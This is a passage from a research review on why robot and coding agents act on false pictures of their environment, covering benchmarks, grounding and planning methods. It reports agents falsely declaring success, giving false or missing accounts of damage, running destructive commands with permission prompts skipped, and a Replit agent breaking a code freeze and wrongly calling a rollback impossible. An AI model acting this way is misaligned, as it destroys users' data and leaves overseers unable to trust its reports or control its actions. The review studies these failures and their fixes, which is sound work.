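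A second agent received the record of that run and was told that the run had failed. It tried to lower a blue cube until the gripper was at a height of 4.5 centimetres, but the gripper stopped at 6.14. The agent decided that the cube had caught on the front wall of the box, so it lifted the cube, moved it inwards and tried again. The gripper stopped at 6.14 centimetres again. The front wall should no longer have been in the way, and the floor of the box was about two centimetres lower, but the agent concluded that the cube was resting on the floor. It spent the rest of the attempt making small sideways adjustments.

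A third agent received the same record and was also told that a lid was holding the cubes at the height of the rim. It closed the empty gripper and lowered it slowly over the box. When the gripper stopped at 6.14 centimetres, the agent pushed the lid off sideways and put all the cubes away.

The first two agents made false predictions, since releasing a cube over a covered box is possible but can't put the cube inside.

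### Telling the agent the cause

Xie and colleagues tested whether agents fail because they misunderstand the scene or because they can't perform the repair. They took failed first attempts from eight geometry and physics tasks, then gave fresh agents the record of the failed attempt and increasing amounts of additional information. Each agent had one retry. Every model worked from its own failures, and the researchers ran the whole test twice.

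| Information added at each stage | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| The measured error, such as the distance from the target | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| The hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| A repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Opus 5.5 recovered in 13 of 30 runs when given only the fact that it had failed, and in 28 of 30 when given the cause. The robot, cameras and model were the same in every run, so its movements must already have been good enough in most of them, and it lacked the diagnosis. Giving it the measured error accounts for about 10 percentage points of the 50-point gain, and giving it the cause accounts for the other 40.

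Knowing the cause reveals much of the solution, since the next step is obvious once an agent knows about a lid. The result therefore shows that Opus 5.5 can act on a correct diagnosis, but not how close it was to making one. Sonnet 5.5 needed more than a diagnosis, because it kept hold of the object on only 30% of first grasps, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.

Opus 5.5 did slightly worse when it also received a working repair. Xie and colleagues think agents followed the instructions too rigidly when something shifted, but the drop was only three runs out of 30, and GPT-6 Astra improved.

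### Declaring success after a failure

In two tasks where failure is hard to see, agents claimed success on 85% of their failed attempts. One is the task with the lid. In the other, a phone doesn't fit in a box that seems large enough, because clear end caps make the phone longer than it looks.

In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent mentioned an anomaly in its written reasoning and then explained it as normal. The agent had looked at the scene again after its last release in only 14% of the false claims. Looking isn't enough when a lid is nearly invisible. On such failures, telling Opus 5.5 to verify every condition of the goal raised its success from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause raised success to 88%.

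The 85% figure comes from tasks with hidden failures, so it would be a poor estimate for ordinary tasks. Espinola and colleagues' simulator ends a run as soon as the task is complete, so an agent that declares success is always wrong. Agents falsely declared success in 287 of 1,400 failed runs, or about 20%.

### Making the same choice again

Xie and colleagues designed their traps to defeat common sense. A sensible person would probably also turn the key clockwise first, and LEAF has no human scores for comparison. A failed first attempt is therefore weak evidence that an agent misunderstands physics. Repeating a choice after seeing it fail is stronger evidence.

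Agents often repeated an action that had just failed. In one task, a card with a weight in one end tips off its shelf if the robot slides it out heavy end first. After this happened, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid it out heavy end first again in 10 of 11 retries. In another task, the robot has to stack four boxes, and one is an empty carton that collapses under weight. After a collapse, the next attempt also ended in a collapse in 15 of 17 cases. Both failures are easy to see. In the task with a lid, no agent removed the lid in any of 36 attempts. These numbers are small and come from four tasks that the researchers selected, but agents that knew the cause succeeded in most or all runs of the same tasks.

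In 51% of the attempts where GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 missed the cause of an anomaly, they attributed it to a slip and changed the speed, force or distance. In another 33%, they treated it as part of the scene.

Agents can sometimes revise an assumption. Zhang, Wang and colleagues secretly reversed the direction of the robot's coordinates in eight pick-up tasks that GPT-6 Astra had already solved, and the model still solved four. In one of these runs, it noted that it had confused forward and backward. The tool's listed limits had also changed, which may have helped.

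### A prompt that asks for small tests

From these failures, Xie and colleagues wrote a one-page prompt called LEAF-Lite. It has five rules:

- Before any action that is hard to undo, make a small, reversible test of the assumption behind it.
- Look again after every release, and check each condition of the goal before finishing.
- After completing a step, check that all the earlier steps are still complete.
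- After a failed attempt, write down the facts and change at least one named choice, such as which end to grasp, rather than just the speed or force.
- Treat an unexpected stop or movement as a sign that some belief about the scene is wrong, and test it.

The rule about earlier steps addresses missed side effects. In the 13 tasks where the simulator recorded intermediate steps, later actions undid a completed step in 36% of Opus 5.5's attempts and about half of GPT-6 Astra's. For example, an agent closing a lid knocked blocks off their marks. Agents restored everything they had undone in at most a third of such attempts.

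The researchers tried the prompt with GPT-6.1 Sol:

| | Plain prompt | LEAF-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Within three attempts | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Undone steps restored | 25% | 60% |
| False claims of success | 22% | 14% |
| Tokens per run | 5.0 million | 3.5 million |

The gain on first attempts is only six of the 120 versions, which could be chance, but it rises to 18 within three attempts. Most of the benefit therefore came after a failure, when the agent had to change a choice.

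The prompt names no task, but its examples of small tests suit this benchmark well. One example is to lower the closed gripper slowly, which is how the successful agent found the lid. Xie and colleagues also wrote the prompt's rules after studying failures on the same 40 tasks. They have not tested the prompt on other models or other tasks, where its effect may be smaller.

### Missing evidence, wrong decisions and poor movement

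LEAF's agents can see most of the objects they need. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that first have to search. The agent drives a robot around a simulated kitchen and may have to find a cup in a closed drawer, read a label under a mug or work out how a box opens. It then presses a button to submit the result. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 23.8% of 500 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 23.2% and Opus 5.5 in 13.8%.

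The researchers traced each unmet requirement back to the first error that the agent didn't repair. Suppose the cup never reaches the tray. If the agent never opened the drawer, it lacked evidence. If it saw the cup and left it there, it made a wrong decision. It may also have knocked the cup over while reaching for something else, or dropped it on the way. These are the shares of failures:

| First unrepaired error | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
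|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Wrong decision | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Side effect | 13% | 7% | 12% |
| Failed movement | 23% | 21% | 19% |

Agents also failed to look for objects that were present. In about a quarter of failures, the agent never opened the drawer or cupboard that held the object, though it had usually seen that container several times.

This method probably understates problems with movement, because a robot that never opens a drawer has no chance to drop what is inside. A separate test, in which the researchers supplied the hidden information and asked for one skill at a time, helps correct for this. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80% of the time and Opus 5.5 81%, but GPT-6 Astra completed 1.7 times as many full tasks as Opus 5.5, so a difference in movement skills can't explain its lead.

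One task repeats LEAF's main finding without a deceptive trap. The agents must open a box with several sliding bolts, some of which block others. When the agents could see which bolt blocked which, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both opened 94% of the boxes. When a cover hid the mechanism, they had to try the bolts and watch what moved. GPT-6 Astra still opened 96%, but Opus 5.5 opened only 37%. In 12 of its 26 failures, Opus 5.5 pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

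### When the arm doesn't do what the agent asked

Nothing is hidden in the tasks Espinola and colleagues used, so movement matters more. The ten tasks come from LIBERO-10, an established test that includes putting groceries in a basket and a mug in a microwave. With high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 44 of 100 runs, Gemini 4 Argon in 43 and Opus 5.5 in 33. Across all models and settings, agents completed the three basket tasks 50% to 58% of the time, but they failed all 180 attempts to put two mugs on the correct plates.

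Part of the difficulty came from the robot's controller. On average, the arm moved only 64% to 72% of the commanded distance, depending on the model. The gripper could therefore stop several centimetres short even when the agent chose the right target. The next observation gave the gripper's true position, so the agent could correct the error, but each correction used one of its 80 calls. A low score on these tasks therefore reflects both the model's errors and the controller's.

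Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra's failures came from missing physical knowledge, poor perception or the controls. In one task, it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. On real robots, it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt, and the researchers stopped the tests.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined single actions instead of whole tasks. It collected GPT-6 Astra's runs on 12 benchmarks, in which the model states an intention with each action. The same model then judged whether each action achieved its intention. The model's verdicts on success matched human labels 79% of the time. Failed grasps were the most common problem on most of the benchmarks. Only 0.2% of failed actions involved an object, order or category that contradicted the stated intention.

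If GPT-6 Astra means to press the wrong key and does so, the action counts as achieved, so the 0.2% figure doesn't show how often it chooses the wrong object. The apparent conflict with RoboQuest, where movement caused about a fifth of failures, is mostly due to a difference in what was measured. Du and colleagues measured whether the robot did what the agent intended, while Liu, Majumder and colleagues measured what kept the task from being completed. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) supports the same division of strengths. Its agent made good decisions about the task but handled contact with objects poorly.

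GPT-6 Astra recovered from 57.7% of the 12,163 failed actions that Du and colleagues analysed. It recovered from 64% of failed grasps but only 36% of failures to line up one object with another, such as a plug with its socket. It recovered from 30% of failures in which a tool touched its target without having the intended effect.

In 9.5% of the grasp failures, the agent kept trying to lift or carry an object after the gripper had lost it. These precondition violations make up about 5% of all failed actions.

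### Predicting physics in games

Games test more directly whether a model can predict a physical result before it acts. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues gave models pictures from six simulators and games and a short list of possible actions, which removes most of the problems with movement. In PHYRE, one of the six, the model has ten attempts to place a ball of one of five sizes in one of 25 squares so that the resulting collisions bring two other balls together. In I-PHYRE, it must remove blocks at the right moments. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra.

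| Success rate | Random actions | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE, first attempt | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.1% | – |
| PHYRE, within ten | 7.6% | 23.1% | 16.4% | 7.2% | – |
| I-PHYRE, within ten | 62.5% | 81.7% | 58.3% | 71.7% | – |
| Angry Birds | 17.6% | 35.3% | 35.3% | 32.4% | 64.7% |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4% | 18.2% | 22.7% | 26.1% | 41.4% |

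The random baseline matters here. A score of 58% in I-PHYRE looks respectable until one sees that random actions reach 62.5%.

Asking the models to predict the result of an action before choosing it didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4's success rate within ten attempts rose from 7.2% to 13.3% in PHYRE but fell from 71.7% to 51.3% in I-PHYRE. Some models described the desired result correctly and then chose an action that didn't produce it. A similar prompt worked much better for newer models in the kitchen study, but the kitchen's rules were written out, whereas here the models had to judge speeds and angles from a picture.

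LEAF-Lite's small tests depend on a related skill, choosing an experiment that will settle a question. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) tested this skill in six open models. Each problem shows a measurement of, for example, a sliding block and leaves four possibilities open. The model can answer at once or pay for another experiment. The researchers then changed the measurement so that a different choice became correct. Without written reasoning, the models kept the same choice in at least 95% of cases. With brief reasoning, they changed their choices more often, but the best model got both versions right in only 5.9% of pairs. Some errors came from misreading the measurement or miscalculating, so the low score isn't due only to poor choice of experiments.

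## What happens when software agents act on a false picture of a system?

A computer often carries out a command that rests on a false assumption, and it may not return an error, whereas a robot's gripper stops when a hidden lid blocks it. In February 2026, a coding agent set out to delete some duplicate cloud resources, but its command, which worked as designed, deleted the live system of an online course platform, including two and a half years of students' work.

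### A record of the wrong system

The platform belongs to DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. The `apply` command creates whatever is missing from that list, and `destroy` deletes everything on it. Both sites shared one Terraform setup, against Claude's advice, because Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month.

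The account by Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, shows how the contents of the state file changed:

| Event | The state file lists | AWS holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs `apply` on a new computer | nothing, because the old file is on another computer | the platform | Terraform starts building duplicates |
| Grigorev interrupts it | the duplicates | the platform and the duplicates | The agent starts deleting duplicates individually |
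| The agent unpacks files from the old computer | the platform | the platform and any remaining duplicates | The old state file replaces the new one |
| The agent runs `destroy` | the platform | the platform and any remaining duplicates | Terraform deletes the platform |

Grigorev had copied the old files across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources, and he didn't notice the agent unpacking them. The agent then reasoned that because Terraform had created the duplicates, Terraform could remove them more cleanly. This reasoning was sound as long as the state file listed only the duplicates. Once the old state file replaced it, the agent could still run `destroy`, but its prediction of what the command would do was false. Grigorev was watching and let the command run because the reasoning seemed logical to him too.

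Terraform normally lists the resources it is about to delete and waits for a "yes". Reading that list would have exposed the mistake, but the agent ran the command with automatic approval. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that Claude Code was in a mode that skips permission requests.

Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the platform would probably have survived if the agent hadn't later swapped the state files.

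The command also deleted the database's automatic backups. AWS support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, restores one every night to test it, and runs all Terraform commands himself.

### Moving files into a missing folder

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move a project's files into a new folder. Gupta has since deleted his post about what happened, so the surviving accounts are second-hand. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, an essay by a writer who read the transcript, gives this sequence:

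1. The agent tried to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent took it to have succeeded.
2. It moved each file to the folder.
3. It listed the original folder, saw no files and reported that this stage was complete.

The agent's plan needed the new folder to exist, and it didn't. But the missing folder did not make the `move` command impossible. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), explains that Windows then treats the destination as a new name for the file. Suppose the agent moves three files, a, b and c, to a folder called `archive` that doesn't exist:

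| Command | Original folder | `archive` |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | a, b, c | does not exist |
| move a to `archive` | b, c | one file, with the contents of a |
| move b to `archive` | c | one file, with the contents of b |
| move c to `archive` | empty | one file, with the contents of c |

Each file overwrites the previous one, so only the last remains. If Windows had returned an error for the missing folder, Gupta would not have lost any files.

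The agent checked its work, but the check couldn't reveal the problem because the original folder ends up empty whether the files have moved safely or overwritten each other. If the agent had looked for the new folder before the first move, it would have discovered its false assumption while every file was still intact.

When Gupta asked the agent to undo the move, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed and eventually told him it had lost his data. Vanlightly argues that agents may be poor at repairing their own damage because the false belief that caused the damage also misdirects the repair. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that Gemini said the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". This was the agent's guess after the event, so it isn't independent evidence of the cause.

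A user of Cursor, another coding tool, lost files in much the same way. According to the bug report *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, the agent wrote a renaming command for bash but ran it in zsh, a different shell. The part that should have given each picture its own name came out empty, so all 883 pictures received the same name in turn and only one survived. Printing the first two new names before renaming anything would have shown that they were identical.

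Newer models still make mistakes of this sort. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, which normally points to the user's personal folder, as a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. These users had given the agent full access without protective restrictions.

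An agent can make such an error even if it knows what commands do. GPT-5.5 got only about 1% of HalluWorld's causal questions about terminal recordings wrong, but an agent about to delete `$HOME` also needs to know which directory `$HOME` points to at that moment.

### A rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The Stack reports that he was using it with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data by rolling the project back to an earlier version, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

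The deletion violated a code freeze that Lemkin had declared, which meant that the agent was not to change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. An agent with an accurate picture of the database could have broken the freeze just as easily.

A false picture of the system may still have contributed. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, but it is unclear from the account how the agent interpreted the empty results. The people involved also hadn't realised that the preview and development versions of the application used the same database.

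Whatever caused the deletion, the agent's statement about the rollback was a hallucination. It declared a possible action impossible, which is the reverse of the usual error. Replit had documented that a rollback reverses database changes, as The Stack points out, so checking the documentation would have exposed the error. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he would have treated a recoverable loss as permanent.

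It is unclear whether the agent was mistaken or deceptive. Lemkin suspected that it had either made up the statement or not known about the recovery options, and he told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future. He didn't publish all his prompts or the full sequence of events. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" doesn't settle the matter, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the cause.

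Replit responded by separating development databases from production databases, which serve real users. This reduces the harm an agent can do if it mistakes a production database for a test copy.

### What 290 reports can and can't measure

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The paper excludes cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

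They analysed the consequences in the 207 reports of harm or attacks. These shares leave out reports that didn't give the relevant information:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
| The agent recognised the harm and apologised | 21% |
| The agent gave a false account | 11% |
| Recovery was easy | 31% |
| Recovery took substantial effort | 29% |
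| Some or all of the harm was permanent | 40% |

The model's behaviour was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. In 76 cases it pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive, and in 50 it went beyond the task. In another 27 it used a tool incorrectly. For example, one agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because `~` is the command shell's shorthand for that folder. These categories describe what the agent did, not what it believed, so they don't show how many cases resemble Gupta's.

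Nor can the collection show how often agents damage files. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = sessions × chance of damage per session × share of damage that reaches the collection

Zhong and colleagues know the number of reports but none of the quantities on the right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ran 100 million sessions. The 158 confirmed incidents would imply damage in about one session in 316,000 if half of all damaging sessions reached the collection, and about one in 6,300 if only 1% did.

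Claude Code may have more reports than Cursor (97 versus 37) because it has more users or because its users report more often, not because it is more dangerous. The outcome percentages may also be unrepresentative. People have little reason to post about a file they restored in ten seconds, which probably raises the share of permanent losses among the reports. They also can't report damage they never notice.

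The researchers also tested whether agents do better with more information about their actions. They built YoloFS, a file system that shows an agent what each command changed, lets it undo those changes, and keeps them provisional until the user accepts them. They connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to serve the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted the user less.

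### The same mistake in different databases

Controlled trials can show how often agents fail because the number of attempts is known. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports 9,468 trials of small open models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, on nine database systems. The databases held the records of an invented shop, with a production copy and a staging copy for tests. Many tasks contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. For instance, one asked the agent to clean up staging, and an agent that confused the two copies could destroy production data. The failure rates come from small models on deliberately risky tasks, so they would be a poor estimate for leading models in everyday work.

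The clearest false assumption appeared in Valkey, a system that keeps data in numbered databases. Its `FLUSHDB` command empties whichever database the connection is using. Every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with permanent losses, the agent meant to empty staging but emptied production. The command was valid in either database, and checking which database was in use would have exposed the mistake. A different layout would have prevented these 23 losses, so they reflect the test setup as much as Valkey itself.

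After each trial, Kaya and colleagues tried to recover the data with whatever the database kept by default. Permanent loss of protected records ranged from none of 432 trials on Cassandra to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, which was enough to undo every such loss. They tried this recovery seconds after the mistake, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone noticed a week later. They had also cleared MySQL's change log before each trial, so more data might be recoverable on a real server.

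In more than half of the 392 trials with losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. One task told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup, so an agent that deleted it was following the instruction. When only original records are counted, losses ranged from zero on Cassandra to 11% on Valkey.

When restricted permissions stopped the agents from dropping tables or emptying whole databases, the agents no longer lost any original records on Valkey and Kafka. Losses barely changed on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, where the agents could still delete individual records.

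Backups did better in a separate test without a language model. A script made 22 kinds of mistake on four database systems, and the vendors' minimum recommended backups restored every protected record. But on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that the script had created by mistake remained after the restore.

The agents' reports were an unreliable guide to what needed restoring. In at least 20% of the damaging trials, the agent gave no usable account of what it had done, usually because it had used up its 15 turns before it could report. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Both figures are lower bounds because the scoring program passed some misleading reports.

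## Does grounding or an explicit world model prevent impossible actions?

Grounding and explicit world models can both prevent many impossible actions, but only as far as their measurements or rules match the environment. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote formal rules for 106 tasks. In a test version with no review of the results, a conventional planner found plans for 101 tasks. All 101 plans were valid under the rules the model had written, but only 73 worked in simulators with the correct rules.

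### Usefulness times the chance of success

When someone spills a drink, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with SayCan, an early system for grounding a robot's plans in what it can do. The model may choose only from a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and each skill gets a score:

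score = chance that the skill is useful for the instruction × chance that it succeeds in the current state

The language model supplies the first number by rating each skill's name as the next line of a plan. A separate network, trained by trial and error, computes the second, called the skill's affordance score, from the robot's camera image. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two numbers, adds it to the written plan and scores all the skills again, until "done" scores highest.

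Take the one-handed kitchen robot, which is holding a bowl in front of a closed fridge and has to fetch an egg. With invented numbers, the first round might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| take egg | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| open fridge | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| put down bowl | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

If the robot chose actions by usefulness alone, it would reach for the egg with a full hand. Multiplying usefulness by the probability of success makes it put down the bowl instead. It is then likely to succeed at opening the fridge, and after that at taking the egg.

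Multiplication makes impossible actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. If the model had rated putting down the bowl at 0.01, the product would be 0.0095, and the robot would try to open the fridge while still holding the bowl. Requiring a minimum chance of success would prevent that error if the estimates were right.

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a copy of an office kitchen, using PaLM, a Google model that has long since been replaced. With affordance scores, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. Without the scores, 67% of the plans were correct. In the real kitchen, 81% of the plans were correct and the robot completed 60% of the tasks. The scores cut planning errors by about half, but the planning figures don't match the paper's claim that grounding nearly doubles performance.

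The gain was largest where the right next step depended on the robot's situation. On the 11 instructions that started from different stages of a task, the share of correct plans rose from 18% to 64%. On the 15 longest instructions, it rose only from 67% to 73%, or one more correct plan.

### Wrong sequences of permitted actions

A fixed list of actions rules out invented ones, because a robot can't choose "use the vacuum cleaner" if the list doesn't include it. The list does much less to prevent the robot from choosing actions in the wrong order. The kitchen robot can arrange its three skills in six ways, but it can execute only one of them from the starting state.

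Affordance scores catch some actions that are out of order because each action is scored when it is due, but each score covers only the next step. In one of Ahn and colleagues' tests, a one-armed robot had to take a bag of chips out of a drawer and close the drawer, so it put the chips on the counter, closed the drawer and picked the chips up again. Putting down the chips it was asked to bring seems unhelpful, and the affordance score shows only that the robot can do it, so the language model has to supply this step.

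Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. On long tasks, the model's errors were mostly stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. Stopping is always possible, so no affordance score would prevent it. An affordance score also would not prevent a robot from slicing salad on a board contaminated by raw chicken, since the slicing would very likely succeed.

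SayCan needed a trained skill and a reliable success estimate for every action on its list. It could not easily respond when a skill with a high score failed. In a test with drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them.

### Letting a planner choose the steps

A conventional planner searches through whole sequences, so it can find steps that look unhelpful on their own. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, combined one with GPT-4:

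1. A human expert writes a PDDL file with the preconditions and effects of every action. The same file serves all tasks of one type.
2. GPT-4 reads a task in ordinary English and writes a second file with the objects, the starting state and the goal. Its prompt includes one solved example.
3. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
4. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

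The language model never chooses a step, so it can't break a precondition that the expert has written down. The study used 20 tasks of each of seven types. These are the shares with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest:

| Type of task | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
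| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

The model solved 97 of 140 tasks with the planner and 24 without it. The size of this gap is out of date because Gemini 3.1 Pro can now solve more formal puzzles on its own than the best conventional planner can.

Most of LLM+P's failures came from facts that GPT-4 left out of the starting state. In the painting tasks, for instance, it didn't state which tiles were connected, so the planner couldn't find a way for the robots to move between them. When GPT-4 wasn't given the solved example, every task failed. It made up a term, `empty`, for a free robot arm and didn't state that one of the blocks was on the table.

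### A valid plan that the robot can't carry out

A missing starting fact is usually noticed because the planner reports that it can't find a plan. A missing precondition is more dangerous because it makes planning easier, so the error can go unnoticed.

Suppose the expert who writes the kitchen robot's rules forgets that it has only one hand, and leaves "hand = empty" out of the preconditions for both "open fridge" and "take egg". The goal is for the robot to hold the egg. From the usual starting state, the planner now finds a plan with two steps:

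| Step | Under the faulty rules | In the real kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| open fridge | possible; fridge ← open | impossible, because the hand holds the bowl |
| take egg | possible; hand ← egg; egg's place ← hand | impossible, because the fridge is shut and the hand is full |

In the final state, the egg and the bowl are in the same hand. A validator that uses the same rules will still accept the plan, since every written precondition holds and the robot reaches its goal.

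A better planner wouldn't help. The correct plan takes three steps and the impossible one takes fewer, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose the impossible one. More generally, a missing precondition can make a shorter, impossible plan appear valid, and planners are very good at finding such plans. LLM+P avoids this problem only if the expert who writes its domain description includes every precondition.

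### When the model also writes the rules

PDDLCoder works without the expert. It receives a plain description of the setting, the objects, the starting state and the goal, plus the names of the actions and the objects each one applies to, but not the actions' preconditions or effects. The agent writes both PDDL files and can edit them, check their syntax and run a planner for up to 50 rounds.

In one type of task, a robot arm has to move coloured rings to pegs of the same colour, and several rings can share a peg. A ring can't be moved until the robot removes any rings above it, but the task description doesn't mention this. Models often omit this precondition, and the planner then has the robot pull out a ring from underneath.

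Laule and colleagues therefore added a reviewer, a separate language-model call that checks the plan for steps that break a stated or implied constraint. The reviewer receives the description and the plan but not the PDDL files, so faulty rules can't affect its review. The agent can revise its rules and run the review again.

These are the numbers of tasks solved with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model from 2026. A task counted as solved only if the plan reached the goal and every action was possible in a simulator whose rules the agent never saw.

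| Type of task | Model plans directly | Model writes rules, no reviewer | Model writes rules, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators (20) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Towers of Hanoi (20) | 12 | 17 | 15 |
| Rings and pegs (30) | 29 | 12 | 28 |
| Satellites (36) | 20 | 26 | 34 |
| All (106) | 79 | 73 | 95 |

Without the reviewer, having the model write formal rules worked slightly worse than asking it for a plan, because of the ring tasks. The model solved 29 of those 30 tasks when it planned directly, so it could evidently follow the stacking constraint. But it often failed to write that constraint down as a rule, and the planner had no other source for it.

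With the reviewer, PDDLCoder solved 16 more tasks than direct planning, and satellite tasks accounted for 14 of the 16. The advantage may therefore depend a lot on the type of task. The researchers ran each task only once, so a difference of one or two tasks means little.

In nine of the 11 remaining failures, the plan didn't work in the simulator, and in the other two there was no plan. One or two of the nine may not be planning errors, because a language model also converts each plan into the simulator's format, and this conversion spoiled about 2% of correct plans in a separate test.

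PDDLCoder relies on the reviewer's knowledge instead of the expert's, so it needs a capable model. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, it solved 65 tasks and produced 31 plans that didn't work. With Llama 4 Scout it solved none, mostly because the model couldn't write valid PDDL. The method also uses many more tokens than direct planning, averaging about 173,000 input tokens and 33,000 output tokens per task, compared with 2,500 and 7,400.

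### Training a model to choose the repairs

A validator can also help train a model. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, started from a system that drafts PDDL files and then repairs them. At each repair step, an orchestrator picks one of 21 routines, such as one that fixes syntax errors or one that removes actions the model invented. The system stops when a planner finds a plan and the validator accepts it.

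The orchestrator is normally a large commercial model. To replace it with a small one, the researchers recorded GPT-5-mini acting as the orchestrator and kept only the runs that ended with an accepted plan. They expanded about 200 of these runs by rewording the tasks and renaming objects, then filtered the results down to about 2,000. They then trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, to imitate the choices in these runs. Three simple rules handle the obvious cases, such as stopping once a plan passes.

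The trained orchestrator, called HALO, did about as well as much larger models:

| Tasks | GPT-5-mini chooses | Gemini 3 Flash chooses | HALO chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Trips, meetings and calendars | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Classical puzzles | 93.0% | 93.0% (some puzzles only) | 95.8% |

Choosing the repairs cost about $0.004 per task with HALO and between $0.06 and $0.22 with the other two.

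HALO's scores are higher than PDDLCoder's 89.6%, but they come from a weaker test. A task counts as a success when the validator accepts the plan under the rules that HALO itself wrote and repaired. By that standard, PDDLCoder without its reviewer would have scored 95% (101 of 106), although only 69% of its plans worked. HALO's scores therefore measure how often it ends up with a consistent set of files, not how many of its plans would work under the correct rules. Some repairs could even get a plan accepted by changing the task, since one routine adds facts to the starting state and another removes facts from it.

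The training carried over to new kinds of task. Mangannavar and colleagues trained on seven of the 11 task types and withheld the other four. Success on the withheld types stayed within about five percentage points of the usual rate for PlanBench tasks and within about eight for classical puzzles. It fell most on tasks that replace ordinary names with misleading or meaningless ones.

The skill of choosing a repair carried over, and it is easier to reuse than knowledge of what actions do. By contrast, models trained to predict the effects of actions did very well in familiar environments but ranked low in GlobeBench's new ones.

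### Checking predictions against a learned model

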